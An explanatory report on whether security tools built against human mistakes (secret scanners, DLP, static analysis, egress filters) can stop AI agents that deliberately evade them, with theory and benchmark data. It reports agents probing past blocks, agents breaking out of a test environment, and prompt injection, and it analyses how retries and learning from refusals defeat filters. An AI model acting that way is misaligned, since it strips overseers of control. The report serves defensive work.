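# Will security tools built against human mistakes catch deliberately evasive AI agents?

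## The four kinds of tool and the user each one assumes

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command shell, a web browser or an interface to other software. Companies use agents to write code, fetch files and draft documents, which puts passwords, customer records and the open internet within the agents' reach. Companies commonly use four kinds of security software to limit the risks. A secret scanner searches code or text for passwords, keys and tokens. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software inspects data leaving an organisation and blocks or reports what looks sensitive. Static analysis checks code for flaws without running it. An egress filter controls which outside addresses a machine or program may contact.

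Most of this software is older than AI agents, and its makers had other users in mind: the programmer who leaves a key in a public file, the employee who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong person, and the intruder who moves stolen files out of a network. Some agents are unlike any of these people. When a control blocks something they need for a task, they look for another way to do it. An agent is evasive if it knows a control is in its way and acts so that the control won't stop it.

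Only some security tools are built on the assumption that users make honest mistakes, so their origins don't establish that they will all fail against deliberate evasion. Secret scanners and most static analysis tools are designed for cooperative authors. But vendors sell DLP products for use against both careless and malicious staff, and network engineers built egress filters partly to guard against intruders. The differences come from how each tool determines what to flag or block.

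### Secret scanners

In software security, a secret is any string that grants access to something, such as a password, a private encryption key, or a token that a program presents to a cloud service. Programmers put secrets into code because it is convenient, and then anyone who can read the code can use them. A scanner searches the project's files, and usually its stored history, and applies up to three tests to what it finds.

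Scanners most often recognize secrets by their format. Many services issue keys with a set prefix, length and alphabet, and the scanner holds a regular expression (a formal description of a text pattern) for each format. GitHub's *Supported secret scanning patterns* lists 532 patterns for keys from particular providers. GitHub also has a shorter list of generic patterns for things like private keys and database addresses that contain a password. Ordinary passwords have no fixed format, so GitHub uses an AI model to detect them.

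Another test measures randomness, on the theory that machine-made keys look more random than words do. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If character *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the string, the entropy in bits per character is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The word "password" scores 2.75, while a 32-character key that uses each of the sixteen hexadecimal digits twice scores 4. The scanner flags strings that score above a threshold, but many harmless strings are random too, such as the identifiers that version-control software gives to every saved change.

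Finally, the scanner checks whether the candidate key is live by trying it on the service that issued it. If the service accepts it, the key works, and the owner knows to deal with that leak first. GitHub runs this check for some provider keys, but not for generic patterns or passwords.

Precision and recall measure how well a tool works. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that it finds. Say a project contains 10 real keys and a scanner raises 20 alerts, 8 of which point to real keys. Its precision is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and its recall is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Loosening the patterns would probably catch the two missed keys but also raise more false alarms.

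Vendors have to balance false alarms against missed secrets. *A Comparative Study of Software Secrets Reporting by Secret Detection Tools* (Basak, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared nine scanners on the same code, and the most precise tool did not have the best recall. SpectralOps, one of the products compared, has three modes that balance the two differently. The study's test set shows the scale of the false-alarm problem. Its compilers ran 761 patterns over public code and got 97,479 candidate strings, of which human reviewers judged 15,084 to be real secrets.

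Concern about false alarms limits what a scanner blocks automatically. GitHub's scanner reports a wide range of secrets after they have been uploaded, but push protection, the feature that refuses an upload, leaves some of them out, such as older versions of certain keys. According to *Secret scanning detection scope*, push protection blocks only a subset of the most identifiable patterns, the ones with "the lowest number of false positives". GitHub reasons that contributors will trust blocks if they are nearly always right, which is sensible for a tool whose users want it to work.

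GitHub assumes that contributors commit secrets by mistake and want its scanner to catch the error. The stated aim of its pattern list is to prevent fraudulent use of secrets "that were committed accidentally". A contributor blocked by push protection can bypass it, and GitHub then sends an alert to the project's security page. Organisations can route bypass requests through a reviewer, which GitHub describes as "unblocking trusted actors".

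One part of the process, revoking exposed keys, does not depend on the author's good faith. According to Microsoft's *What is secret scanning?*, GitHub notifies the company that issued an exposed key if that company is a partner, and the issuer can then revoke or replace the key. A revoked key is useless to anyone who took it, whatever their motive. But revocation starts only after the scanner has recognised the key.

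### Data-loss prevention

Sensitive data is harder for DLP to recognize than keys are because it comes in more forms. DLP also has to judge context, since a payroll file is fine on the payroll server but not attached to an email to a stranger.

According to Microsoft, its DLP product, Purview, checks content by searching for keywords and regular-expression matches, then running a validation function on each match, then looking for supporting evidence nearby. For a payment card number, it might match the right number of digits, apply an arithmetic check that nine out of ten random numbers would fail, and search for an expiry date close by. Machine-learning classifiers handle material that no pattern captures. A policy then combines the content with the situation in which it appears. Microsoft's example is an email carrying 95 US Social Security numbers to a recipient outside the organisation.

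Fingerprinting detects types of document that an organisation already knows about. An administrator uploads a blank form, such as a patent application template, and the software converts its pattern of words into a hash, a short value computed from the text from which nobody can rebuild the original. The software then treats outgoing documents that contain the same pattern as patent applications. Microsoft lets the administrator set how much of the text must match, from 30% to 90%, or require an exact match. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but more misses, which is the precision and recall trade-off again.

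Broadcom's *Symantec Data Loss Prevention* offers a similar range under other names: matching against the organisation's actual records, matching against indexed documents, machine learning, and text extraction from images. Broadcom warns that pattern matching alone can cause high false positive rates.

None of this helps on a channel the software does not watch, so vendors compete on coverage. Microsoft lists email, shared files, chat, office applications, laptops and web traffic to more than 34,000 cloud applications. Broadcom's network products sit where traffic leaves a customer's network, and connect to the mail system and the web proxy (a relay for staff computers' web requests).

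When an action matches a policy, the software can warn the user, quarantine the file, block the action, or block it unless the user types a justification. Both vendors offer this last option, the override. It suits an office, where the sender often has a good reason that the software cannot detect, and where people who give a false justification under their own name risk their jobs. The value of a typed justification is much less clear when the sender is an agent.

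Makers and users of data loss prevention (DLP) tools do not quite agree on whom the tools are meant to stop. Microsoft's training text *Data loss prevention overview* says that Purview helps prevent users from sharing sensitive content "accidentally, rather than intentionally", and that a determined enough user will "find another way to do so". Texas A&M runs the same product, but its *Data Loss Prevention* tells staff that Purview protects against "accidental exposure and intentional exfiltration". Broadcom promises to stop "careless, compromised, or malicious users in their tracks".

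The two positions are easier to reconcile when each component is considered separately. Broadcom bundles its content inspection with behaviour analytics, which builds a baseline of each user's normal activity and scores departures from it. Microsoft's *What is data loss prevention (DLP)?* assigns the detection of malicious insiders to insider-risk software, which it lists separately from data classification. The claim to catch people acting deliberately therefore rests more on monitoring behaviour than on recognising content. But baselines drawn from office workers may work poorly for agents, which can open several hundred files in an ordinary afternoon's work.

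### Static analysis

Static analysis tools scan a program's source code for flaws before anyone runs it. The simple ones report every line that matches a rule. A rule might describe a call to an outdated encryption routine or a command that executes whatever text it receives.

More elaborate tools trace data through a program. The analyst first lists the sources, where untrusted data enters the program (such as a form on a web page), and the sinks, where untrusted data can do damage (such as a database command). The tool marks every value from a source as tainted, along with any variable that stores a tainted value and anything a function computes from one. A step that cleans the data removes the mark. If tainted data reaches a sink, the tool reports the whole path so that the programmer can see where a cleaning step is missing. The standard example of a flaw these tools catch is SQL injection,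 which lets a visitor run database commands by typing them into a search box.

Most static analysis tools are designed to treat text that a visitor submits through a form as hostile, but to trust the person who wrote the program. Their rules therefore describe common errors made by well-meaning programmers. Some scanners do look for malicious code, especially in packages that developers download from strangers.

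Chess and McGraw, whom Basak and colleagues cite, argued that a high share of false positives can lead to 100 percent false negatives, because people stop using the tool. A tool maker who takes this warning seriously will leave out rules that flag a lot of harmless code. That is often a good trade-off when the aim is to catch honest mistakes, but a worse one if some of the code comes from an author who wants to avoid detection.

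### Egress filters

NCSC Ireland's *Ingress & Egress Filtering* defines egress filtering as monitoring, controlling and restricting the traffic that leaves a network. A filter can sit on the machine itself or on the network link. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues methods of attack and defence, lists the main strategies in *Outbound Traffic Filtering*: block everything by default, limit the hosts that machines may contact, limit the protocols they may use, or restrict the content they may send.

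Blocking by default means refusing everything except what is on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations or actions. The filter checks the destination of each outgoing connection against the list and drops the connection if there is no match. A proxy can make finer decisions because every web request passes through it. It can judge a page's full address as well as the site's name, and in some set-ups it can also read the content.

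Traffic alerts instead depend on the pattern of connections over time. The US standards institute NIST recommends two kinds in a control that myctrl.tools reproduces as *SC-7(10) Prevent Exfiltration*. One compares the volume and type of traffic with what the organisation expects. The other looks for beaconing, the regular short calls that malicious software makes to the person controlling it.

Beaconing suggests an intruder rather than a careless employee, and the stated purposes of egress filtering include stopping intruders. In *Filter Network Traffic*, MITRE gives the aim as limiting "adversary movement and data exfiltration" and mentions blocking command-and-control traffic, which intruders use to control the machines they have broken into. NIST's guidance covers "both the intentional and unintentional exfiltration of information". Address rules also work regardless of motive, so a connection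 to a forbidden host fails whether a typing error, an intruder or an agent caused it.

GitHub has built an egress filter specifically for agents and has been unusually open about its limits. Copilot cloud agent is GitHub's AI programmer, which works on a task by itself on a temporary machine and submits its changes for review. By default, a firewall limits the agent's internet access to GitHub's own services and a recommended allowlist, mainly the public sites from which programmers download software packages. Owners can add whole domains or single paths to the allowlist. When the firewall blocks a request, the human reviewer sees a warning in the agent's submission with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Since April 2026, administrators have been able to manage these settings across an entire organisation, as GitHub announced in *Organization firewall settings for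 Copilot cloud agent*.

In the same documentation, GitHub lists the firewall's limits. The firewall applies only to processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, and only within GitHub's own hosted environment. It does not cover the set-up steps that owners configure, or the separate servers that give the agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. GitHub also warns that "sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall", which could lead to unauthorised network access and data exfiltration. It says the firewall protects in common scenarios but "should not be considered a comprehensive security solution".

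Allowlists in general are also limited because every permitted service is a potential indirect path, meaning a route to the outside through that service instead of a direct connection. The list cannot be empty, since an agent that writes software has to download packages. How much this limit matters depends on what the permitted services accept and pass on, which the filter does not control.

### Erring, hijacked and evasive agents

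GitHub cites "unexpected behavior from Copilot, or malicious instructions" as the two reasons for the firewall. ekr (2026), in a working draft on AI security policy, makes a similar distinction between models that misbehave with no adversary present and models that misbehave because an attacker supplied the input. This distinction is good but too coarse for judging these tools, because "no adversary present" covers two different cases.

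An agent can leak a key by mistake, for example by copying a configuration file that contains one into a public project. The key is still in its issuer's original format, so it matches the scanner's pattern, and the scanner is as likely to catch it as if a careless programmer had made the same mistake.

An outsider can also misdirect an agent by planting instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads in the course of its work. The model treats these instructions as orders, which is called prompt injection. The attacker has a destination in mind for the data, so the situation resembles an ordinary intrusion, and an allowlist that leaves out the attacker's server offers some protection.

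Another kind of agent works around a block to finish its task. A block here is a control's refusal that the agent can see, such as a denied request or a rejected file. Nobody has attacked the agent, and it may have no use for the data beyond the job. *Emergent Cyber Behavior* (2026), from the security company Irregular, describes this behaviour in experiments where agents did routine office work on a simulated company network. None of the agents' standing instructions mentioned security or hacking, though some included the usual encouragement to analyse an error and find a way to proceed. Irregular's explanation is that models trained on a lot of security writing often respond to "access denied" as a security researcher would, by probing further, where a typical employee would stop.

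The evasive agent is a poor match for every user described above. It has legitimate access, which the intruder lacks, and it continues after a warning that would stop the careless employee. Its evasion is adaptive if it also uses the control's earlier responses to choose its next attempt. An adaptive agent can learn from the same visible refusals that make push protection and policy tips pleasant for honest users.

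The boundaries are not always sharp. In one of Irregular's scenarios, a malicious user had made the original request, so the case involved both misuse and evasion. Nobody can directly observe whether an agent knows a control stands in its way, either. An agent that gets an error and tries a different download site may have recognized a security rule, or may have seen only a broken link. Investigators have to infer which from the agent's written reasoning, if there is any, and from what it did next.

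### What security bodies and AI companies recommend

Three answers to the question of whether existing tools suffice were in circulation by late summer 2026, and at first sight they conflict.

Irregular concluded in March that standard security products "were not designed to address the risk of agentic threat actors". This is mostly right, though DLP and egress filters were designed partly with deliberate adversaries in mind. But the products may still stop agents they were not designed for. Irregular's evidence that they fail comes from its own experiments, in which agents got past the controls in a meaningful fraction of runs. The company works in AI security and stands to gain if the standard products look inadequate.

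The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, seems to take the opposite view. In its *Incident Report* of August 2026, it advises organisations that "the most effective response remains standard cyber hygiene". But AISI wrote this for outside companies preparing for a threat, after agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people. For its own testing, AISI is going beyond hygiene. It now requires a positive justification for internet access, and it is building finer network controls and introducing monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions as they happen. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also urged additional safeguards for agents on 20 August, including sandboxing (running them in a sealed-off environment) and active human oversight, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

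Later that month, OpenAI took a position between the two in its report on an incident in which its own agents had broken out of a test environment. It said that the fundamentals "remain as vital as ever", but that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. A week earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had announced that the company would rely on monitoring, alignment and security measures together. *The Defender's Window*, by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise describes systems in which several independent controls would have to fail at once before anything catastrophic happened.

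Much of the disagreement arises because the parties mean different controls. OpenAI's fundamentals are least privilege (giving a program only the access its job requires), isolation and strong authentication. Of the four kinds of tool, only egress filtering clearly belongs on that list. AISI's hygiene is a broad programme of basic precautions, including care with code from outsiders. Neither body specifically endorsed secret scanners, DLP or static analysis, so the claim that the basics still work is little reassurance to a company that has all three.

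OpenAI's demand for independence is also harder to meet than it sounds. If two controls each miss one attempt in ten and their misses are unrelated, about one attempt in a hundred gets past both. If they miss the same attempts, the rate stays at one in ten and the second control adds nothing. A secret scanner and a DLP system that search for the same key formats are likely to have a combined miss rate close to one in ten. Pairing either with an egress filter should work better, because a rule about addresses does not depend on recognising what is in the message.

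## What theory says about catching a program that adapts

The problem of using controls built for mistakes against users who act on purpose is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and it asked a panel of experts to plan the necessary research. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that existing machines could not support this securely. Their designers had assumed a benign environment, so the controls "are there to contain accidents or errors". The panel worried about a user who already has legitimate access and can run his own programs. An evasive AI agent is in much the same position, whatever its motives.

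Computer scientists have since learned a good deal about what a defence against such a user can achieve. Some of their results are about recognising bad programs and others are about limiting what any program can reach, and the two kinds lead to quite different conclusions.

### The limits of detection

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He then asked whether any procedure could examine a program and always correctly tell whether it is a virus.

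Suppose such a procedure, D, exists. Somebody can write a program that runs D on itself and does the opposite of what D predicts. If D returns "virus", the program exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D returns "not a virus", the program spreads, so it is one. D is wrong either way, so no procedure can be right about every program. Mathematicians call such a yes-or-no question undecidable.

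Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, had already proved a far more general result. No general method can determine from a program's text whether it has a given property, if the property concerns what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, connects this to viruses through the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever finishes. If you remove any program's ability to infect files and then add an infection at the end, the result is a virus only if the original part finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can.

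Rice's theorem affects static analysis most directly of the four kinds of tool, because static analysis tries to predict what programs will do. Any tool that checks for a type of behaviour and always finishes must get some programs wrong. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur reviewed such results for malware and list several more undecidable problems, including detecting behaviour that starts only on a particular trigger.

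A secret scanner solves an easier problem. Whether a file contains a string in a certain format depends only on the text, so a regular expression can check it correctly every time. But the key's owner cares whether somebody could recover the key from the file, and that depends on what the recipient does with the text. As Cohen wrote, "information only has meaning in its interpretation". A scanner that matches its patterns perfectly can therefore still miss a key that the recipient is able to recover.

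Evans points out that these proofs establish only that every detector is wrong about some program, so a detector could still be right nearly all the time. The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle find out whether a program would ever stop by running it until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. This is impractical, because even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2^131,072 possible states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Rice remarked that special methods would exist for particular cases.

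Cohen proved that every detector fails on some program. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), by David Chess and Steve White, proves a stronger result by describing a single virus that no detector can identify without error. The virus changes form as it spreads, and it has so many possible forms that any detector will be wrong about at least one of them. The result holds even if the detector is allowed to mistake one virus for another. But Chess and White noted that real scanners raise false alarms on countless programs that will never exist on anyone's computer, and nobody minds. They saw no reason why a scanner could not catch their virus well enough for practical purposes.

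For understanding adaptive agents, the most useful point in Cohen's argument is probably that whoever moves last has the advantage. In his proof, the programmer already has the detector when writing the contradictory program. Conversely, a defender who has a sample of a particular virus can usually write a detector for it. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), an earlier version of the argument, compares this to the cowboy's proverb that every horse can be ridden and every rider can be thrown. An adaptive agent moves after the filter at every attempt, while the filter's rules stay the same until somebody updates them. But the agent typically sees only a few refusals, which reveal far less than the complete detector available to the programmer in Cohen's proof.

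### Confining a program

None of these results limits a defender's ability to refuse access. Unplugging a machine from the network stops every program on it from reaching the internet, and nobody has to work out which ones are malicious. Similarly, Evans argues that controls that intercept a program's actions as they happen do not have to predict anything, and that no theorem prevents them from being perfect. The difficulty is in defining malicious behaviour so that the controls do not also block useful work.

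Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run an untrusted program on confidential data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He considered leaks harder to deal with than bad results in one respect. A leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves wrong output as evidence.

The simplest solution is total isolation, which forbids the program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, because even innocuous requests to the operating system can leak information. He relaxed the rule to allow a call if the customer trusts the called program not to leak, or if that program is confined as well. By this standard, there should be grounds for believing that each service on an agent's allowlist will not leak the agent's data, and a familiar domain name is weak evidence of that.

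Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a confined program can leak information. Storage channels are places where the program can write and an outsider can read. Legitimate channels exist to carry some information out, but a program can abuse them to carry more. Covert channels are side effects of the program's running that an outsider can observe. Nobody intended them for communication, but the program can use them to send information. He doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

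Lampson proposed letting the customer determine everything that goes into legitimate and covert channels, and having the operating system enforce those choices. Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel, replied to him in 1975. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner concluded that systems could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty.

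Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. This protects large amounts of data much better than small amounts. At one bit per second, a gigabyte of customer records would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes.

An agent that is trying to get around a block to finish a job is more likely to go through a permitted service than a covert channel. A covert channel needs a receiver who is watching for the signal and can decode it. Lampson's untrusted program has such a receiver, its owner, but the agent usually does not. The agent also needs a service that will respond in the ordinary way. Covert channels are a more serious worry when an outsider has hijacked the agent or when several agents cooperate.

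### Noninterference

Lampson explained the problem through examples. A general definition of leaking nothing came nine years later, when Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined a property they called noninterference. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. A "user" can also be a program.

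To check for noninterference, take any sequence of commands *w* from all the users of a system. Then delete the commands that came from group *G*, and compare what some outsider *u* would see in each case:

output(*u*, *w*) = output(*u*, *w* without *G*'s commands)

If the two sides are equal for every possible sequence and every outsider, *G* does not interfere with the outsiders. If *G* is an AI agent, this means people outside the company would see exactly the same things whether or not the agent had acted.

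Few companies would want that, since they need the agent's output. Goguen and Meseguer allow for this by letting a policy exempt particular channels. A company could require, for example, that an agent affect the outside world only by submitting its work to a human reviewer, who decides whether to release it. John Rushby extended the theory in 1992 to handle policies like this, which let information pass through an intermediary but not directly. Reid (2019), in *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies*, regards this as the accepted extension. A proof that a system satisfies such a policy would rule out every other route in the model, without any tool having to recognise a secret. But it would not prevent a leak if the reviewer approved a submission containing a secret.

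Noninterference is also stricter than many systems need. Purdue University's slides suggest it may be too strong, using encryption as an example. Encrypted output still depends on the secret message, so sending it violates the rule even if no outsider can read it.

The guarantee is also limited to what is in the model. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the model's output function includes everything the system shows its users. If the modeller leaves out an observable side effect, that side effect could be a covert channel despite the proof. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside the problems of verifying who a user is and of inference, in which someone works out a secret from information they are allowed to have. For example, someone can deduce a colleague's salary from published averages without breaking any noninterference rule.

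### The reference monitor

Anderson's panel had proposed a more practical design ten years earlier, called a reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program, and allows only what the program's user has permission to do. The permissions form a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. Each cell lists the permitted kinds of access, such as reading or writing.

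Anderson wrote that people can rely on the mechanism only if it is tamper-proof, runs on every access, and is small enough to analyse and test completely. The panel found that a Honeywell computer of the time did not meet these requirements. It suspended its memory checks whenever its supervisor program was running, so the checks did not cover every access. Treating the supervisor as part of the monitor did not help, because the supervisor and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

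The same requirements are a useful test of the controls around agents. GitHub's firewall for Copilot applies only to processes the agent starts through its shell tool, so it does not meet the requirement to check every access. A filter fails the first requirement if it runs on a machine where the agent has administrator rights. A large language model that monitors another model cannot currently meet the third, because nobody can analyse such a model completely.

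Testing a system by attacking it is a poor substitute for that analysis. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into its systems, and every attempt the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that if a team failed to find a way in, the system's security would still be unknown.

Even a perfect reference monitor enforces only the permissions someone has set. Cohen demonstrated this in 1984 on a Univac computer that followed the Bell-LaPadula rules, a military scheme to stop secrets from flowing down to people with lower clearance. Within 26 hours of computer time, he had a virus that could move from one security level to a higher one. The rules allowed this movement, so the virus exploited no flaw in the system. Similarly, an agent with permission to read customer records and to post to a public website could publish those records, and the monitor would approve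 each action.

### How retries change the odds

The filters that companies actually use are imperfect, so it matters how many times an agent can try. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attempts to get a piece of data past it, and each attempt is independent of the others. If a block costs the agent nothing and it tries 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

or about 64%. A better filter helps, but less than one might hope. With a 99% catch rate, the chance over 20 attempts is still about 18%.

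If the first block ends the session, the agent has to succeed on its first attempt, and its chance of success falls to 5%. If the third block ends the session, the chance is about 14%. These figures assume the agent cannot start a new session. Twenty new sessions with one attempt each bring the chance back to 64%.

Real attempts are seldom independent. If there are 20 ways to write the data and the filter misses exactly one, an agent that picks at random every time has the same 64% chance of success over 20 attempts. But an agent that never repeats a refused form is certain to succeed by the twentieth attempt. An agent that used the refusals to work out what the filter blocks would probably need fewer.

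Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. An agent's attempts may all share some flaw, such as a telltale feature that it never changes. If the filter recognises the feature, it catches every attempt. Otherwise, the first attempt gets through. If the filter has a 95% chance of recognising the feature, the agent has a 5% chance of getting through, however many times it tries.

A 95% catch rate is thus compatible with anything from a 5% to a 100% chance of a leak over 20 attempts. Ending the session on the first block cuts that chance from 100% to 5% for an agent that never repeats a failure, but makes no difference for an agent whose attempts all share a flaw. Consequences for a block are therefore most valuable against the agents that learn fastest, though they also interrupt honest work after false alarms.

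### What theory predicts for the four tools

A tool's ability to catch an evasive agent should depend partly on whether it judges content or access. Secret scanners, static analysis and the content checks in DLP all have to recognise something, and an agent may be able to disguise what they look for. An egress filter that checks only destinations does not have this weakness, and is likely to fail mainly when traffic goes through a permitted service or bypasses the filter.

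Whether an agent can probe the tool should also matter. Cohen warned that if a detector reports an event only once it becomes unusually frequent, an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. Varying the threshold would make it harder to find. He added that even a known threshold might force a virus to spread slowly, so a control that an agent has learned to evade may still limit the damage. Unlike push protection, a scanner that silently alerts the security team gives an adaptive agent no feedback to learn from, but the secret is already in the project by the time of the alert.

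In theory, a block does more good if it has consequences. Lampson observed in passing that a badly behaved program may be caught because it tries to escape. Most of the tools in the previous section attach weaker consequences to a blocked attempt. A sender can override a DLP block by typing one sentence. Copilot's firewall does report blocked requests to a human, but only when the agent submits its work, and by then the agent may have made many more attempts.

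## How the tools score on ordinary human mistakes

Most tests of these tools use code or documents in which people have left secrets or flaws by accident. Researchers run each tool once and compare its alerts with a list of the right answers. Anything a tool misses in these tests is something no one tried to hide.

### Secret scanners

In 2023, Basak and colleagues compared nine scanners on SecretBench, a collection of 818 public GitHub projects. It contains 15,084 confirmed secrets, but only 4,457 are distinct, because many are copies of the same string in different files and saved versions. The scanners' results varied widely, and none had both high precision and high recall. These results are now out of date, since GitHub, for one, has added detection of passwords and database addresses.

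| Scanner | Alerts | Precision | Distinct secrets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 1,721 | 75% | 36% |
| Gitleaks | 45,932 | 46% | 88% |
| "Commercial X" (name withheld) | 86,607 | 25% | 48% |
| ggshield | 167,046 | 19% | 46% |
| TruffleHog | 90,982 | 6% | 52% |
| git-secrets | 94,491 | 5% | 21% |
| Repo-supervisor | 181,310 | 2% | 17% |
| Whispers | 416,516 | 0.6% | 38% |
| SpectralOps | 1,547,994 | 0.3% | 67% |

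GitHub's recall depends heavily on whether you count distinct secrets or every copy. Its scanner found 36% of the distinct secrets somewhere in the right project, but it pinpointed only 408 of the 15,084 copies, or 3%. (The paper's text also gives 6%, which matches neither count.) The 36% is more relevant to an owner who wants to revoke a leaked key, because one alert is enough. But it is probably slightly too high, because the researchers accepted approximate string matches and credited the scanner with 1,606 distinct secrets from 1,292 correct alerts.

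For every 1,000 copies of secrets, GitHub's scanner pinpointed 27 and raised 28 false alarms. Gitleaks, an open-source scanner, pinpointed 859 but raised about 1,650 false alarms.

Gitleaks had an advantage in this test. SecretBench drew its candidates from the output of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, so its answer key mostly leaves out secrets that both tools miss. In *AssetHarvester*, Basak, English and colleagues (2024) later found 86 secrets missing from the key. They also ran the same nine scanners on 2,114 database secrets from 188 of the projects. TruffleHog had the best recall, at 40%, and ggshield the best precision, at 49%. Gitleaks found 2% of the secrets. GitHub's scanner found none, because its patterns did not yet cover databases.

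Basak and colleagues inspected 50 missed secrets per tool to learn why the tools missed them. Some detection rules contained errors, and some services had no rule. One tool skipped a file type to avoid false alarms, although that type was among the five that held the most secrets.

Checking whether keys are live removes most false alarms, but it also removes many correct alerts. When TruffleHog reported only the keys that passed this check, its precision rose from 6% to 90%, while its output fell from about 91,000 alerts to 611 and its correct alerts fell from roughly 5,400 to 550. Many of the lost correct alerts were presumably for dead keys, which matter little, but TruffleHog also drops a working key if it can't reach the issuer's server.

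Language models can also cut false alarms. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained one to sort 3,000 strings that regular expressions had picked out, half of them real secrets. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.985 out of 1. Real secrets are rarer in practice, making up about 15% of the candidates in SecretBench. If the model flags 98.5% of real secrets and 1.5% of harmless strings, its precision there would still be about 92%. Because the model only sorts strings that the regular expressions pick out, it can't catch secrets they miss.

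A more recent benchmark suggests that scanners still miss many secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (Gorijala, 2026) tested nine scanners on 194 credentials that one organisation's live web applications were sending to visitors' browsers. These were hard cases, because every credential had already got past the organisation's earlier checks. TruffleHog found 37% of them at 90% precision, while SecretFinder found 32% and raised 1,402 false alarms. Gorijala's own tool scored highest, at 78%, and 27 credentials escaped all nine scanners.

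Gorijala's results also show how much a scanner's recall depends on its rules. The test added six rules to the scanners that accept custom ones, covering the kinds of key most common in that organisation. On a subset of 129 credentials, the extra rules raised TruffleHog's recall from 7% to 50%. A company that uses a scanner's default rules may have recall much closer to 7% than it realises.

### How formatting affects detection

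A regular expression matches a key together with whatever is next to it, and programmers write keys in many different contexts. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) measured how much the context affects detection. It generated sample keys from a scanner's own rules, so the scanner should catch every one. It then put the samples into twelve variations of ordinary code, such as a quoted value, a configuration file or a web address, and checked whether the right rule fired. The main experiment covered 24 rules, with 120 samples for each combination of rule and variation.

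The first scanner was an open-source tool written by Mishra. The right rule fired more than 99.7% of the time in eleven of the twelve variations, but only 52% of the time in the twelfth, where the key ended in a particular punctuation mark. Five rules caused this drop. About one in 64 keys of one common type would end that way by chance, and the scanner would miss them without warning.

Gitleaks had a different fault. In one common arrangement of code, it missed six of the nine types of key it could otherwise detect. Neither project's own tests revealed these problems, because the test examples always put the key in a standard position.

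TruffleHog had no trouble with formatting, but it covered the fewest types of key. Some of its detectors look for related information near a key, so a benchmark of isolated keys would underrate it. Its detection rate was 0.667 on a lone key and 0.828 on a key in a realistic settings file.

Mishra declined to rank the three scanners, even though Mishra's own had the highest raw recall. On the 400 keys used for the comparison, each scanner caught either all or none of the samples of a given type. The test therefore amounted to ten observations, one for each type, and more samples of the same types would have added nothing. In the most lopsided comparison, Mishra's scanner detected four types that TruffleHog missed, and TruffleHog detected none that Mishra's missed. If the two tools were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance one time in eight.

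The false-alarm results also varied with the test data. On 700 harmless strings chosen for the test, Mishra's scanner raised 17 false alarms, while Gitleaks and TruffleHog raised none. On 292,527 lines of real code, Mishra's scanner had the lowest false-alarm rate of the three. Much of that advantage came from Mishra's own project, which contains many sample keys that the scanner ignores. In the other three projects, Mishra's scanner raised 10 alerts, Gitleaks 12 and TruffleHog 27.

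### Static analysis

Static analysis is easier to test on real mistakes, because public records of known vulnerabilities often identify the change that repaired each one. Researchers can run a tool on the code from before and after the repair, and a good tool should flag the first version and pass the second.

In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran security tools on 20,000 cases of C and C++ code dated from 2016 to 2025, half of them vulnerable and half repaired. They counted a case as flagged if the tool raised at least one qualifying alert in the files the repair changed. Infer and GitHub's CodeQL trace how a program behaves, while Semgrep mostly matches patterns in the code.

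| Tool | Vulnerable code flagged | Repaired code flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

The tools scored poorly. An alert from any tool except the 2024 release of Infer was almost no evidence that the flaw was present. CodeQL's recall nearly tripled in five years, but its false alarms rose just as fast.

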